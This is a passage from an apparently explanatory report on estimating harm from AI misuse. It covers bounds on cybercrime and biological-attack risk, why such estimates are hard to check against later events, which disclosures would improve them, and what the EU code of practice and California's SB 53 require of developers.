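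Upper bounds are useful when even pessimistic inputs give an acceptable answer. Suppose a company's own staff send 20,000 queries a day to an unprotected model. If at most one query in 1,000 is adversarial, every such query succeeds, and the average success does at most $10,000 of harm, the expected harm is at most $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. A company with a limit of $1 billion a year doesn't need a more precise estimate. Anterola and colleagues similarly find that internal use is the only kind of access that clearly stays below their $1 billion reference. Access for vetted customers stays below it with their low and central estimates of cybercrime, but near the high estimate the result is within a factor of two of the reference, so a modest error in the assumed safeguards could reverse that conclusion.

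A bound fails if one of its ceilings is wrong, and the ceiling on average harm is the easiest to get wrong. In the company's case, a one in 50,000 chance that a success leads to a $10 billion disaster would add $200,000 to the average harm per success and raise the yearly bound to about $1.5 billion.

A lower bound can also be enough to settle a question, such as whether public access to Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, as Anterola and colleagues claim. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's complaint centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, reporting $16.6 billion in losses, which the researchers treat as a floor for worldwide cybercrime losses. If AI added the same 14 percent to this much smaller figure, the extra harm would be about $2.3 billion, still more than $1 billion. Calculated from this floor, the extra harm would be less than $1 billion if AI added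 less than 6 percent, or if AI also helped defenders prevent enough crime to bring the net increase below that amount.

For biological attacks, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. This bound is weak because, by the rule of three, four years without an attack under constant conditions would only put the rate below about 0.75 a year. If an attack killed a million people, that rate would allow up to 750,000 expected deaths a year. Lowering the bound to one attack in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without an attack. Conditions have also changed as models have become stronger, and a year without an attack when models were weak is poor evidence about the next year with stronger ones.

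### Checking an estimate against later events

Murray and colleagues say that data on harm linked to AI is still too scarce to validate risk models against observed harm. Analysts also need to know which part of the harm to attribute to AI, which is hard even for common crimes. The SaferAI team notes that ransom payments and recovery costs can change greatly from year to year, and that ransomware gangs change their methods. The gang Cl0p, for example, increasingly steals files without encrypting them.

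A large error would show up despite this noise, but a moderate one might not. If yearly losses normally rose or fell by 30 percent, nobody could detect the 14 percent increase that Anterola and colleagues assume, let alone tell whether 14 was a better estimate than 7. Errors in estimates of rare disasters are even harder to detect. In the earlier biological example, AI raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.00045 to 0.00405 a year, and decades without an attack would be likely at either rate.

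SaferAI's estimates are also conditional on what AI can do, so nobody can test them fairly until AI reaches the specified capability. The estimates for an AI that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench can't be tested yet, because in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues still listed the best BountyBench result as 5 of 47 flaws. To test the estimates properly, an analyst would have to record in advance what losses to expect, in which year, and with what AI.

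Some inputs are easier to check than the total. An operator can predict how many of next month's flags reviewers will confirm, or how often a new group of testers will succeed. Comparing these predictions with the results can show within weeks that *p* or *s* is wrong. The comparison provides no evidence about harm per success, which is the largest source of error in the invented example.

### What disclosure would help

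Evidence about harm would help most. A developer that confirms a serious case of misuse could try to find out whether the attack worked, how much the victim lost and how much the model contributed. SaferAI's team says that public data mostly covers successful attacks, since attackers reveal little and victims often stay silent to protect their reputations. Developers have records of many failed attempts, and police and insurers know about many of the losses, so together they could estimate the chance of success and the damage far better than any of them could alone.

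A count of banned accounts is much less useful for estimating the adversarial share than a reported share with a stated unit, along with the total number of queries or accounts and the classifier's error rates. To interpret a success rate, readers need the number of tries, the testers' skill and the judge's error rate. If such disclosures halved the standard deviations for both share and harm in the invented example, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 16 instead of 130.

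An auditor checking a claim about restricted access would need the data on identity checks, monitoring and account security that Anterola and colleagues call for, as well as evidence about whether people can get access through someone else. The researchers warn that some of these figures may not be public. For the baseline, they suggest victim surveys, insurance claims and reports from companies that respond to break-ins.

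Developers reasonably object to some disclosures, because a detailed account of a successful attack can help the next attacker. Totals and error rates reveal much less, so a developer could publish those figures and show the individual cases only to an auditor or regulator.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI (2024)* surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62 to 87 percent agreed that independent audits before release would be. These are opinions about reducing risk, and they do not show how much reporting would improve a risk estimate.

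### What current rules require

The voluntary EU code gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission's chapter requires those who sign to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate".

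Signatories must use measurable tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They define these tiers by what a model can do and may supplement them with risk estimates. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but the chapter does not specify its size. With an estimate as uncertain as the one above, a developer would need a central estimate of about 1/130 of the limit to be 95 percent sure of staying under the limit.

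The EU's AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the office a report with its risk estimates, the results of relevant tests, and at least five random examples from each test. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which gives a useful ratio. The public gets a summary with high-level descriptions, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

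The incident reports required by the code could improve estimates of harm per success. After learning that its model contributed to an incident, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 days to report a death. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events that led to it.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report on their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that they must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *What SB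 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Public-records laws do not cover these incident reports, but the state will publish anonymised totals once a year.

The law covers catastrophes, including single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause billion-dollar damage. A developer could therefore comply without estimating the harm from a million small frauds or from wrong medical answers to ordinary users. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a standard that applies to all developers.

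In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for stronger national rules. It contrasts California's law with New York's RAISE Act, which in the version it described would have barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. An agency with that power could require every developer to report the adversarial share in the same unit and to test success rates with the same number of tries.
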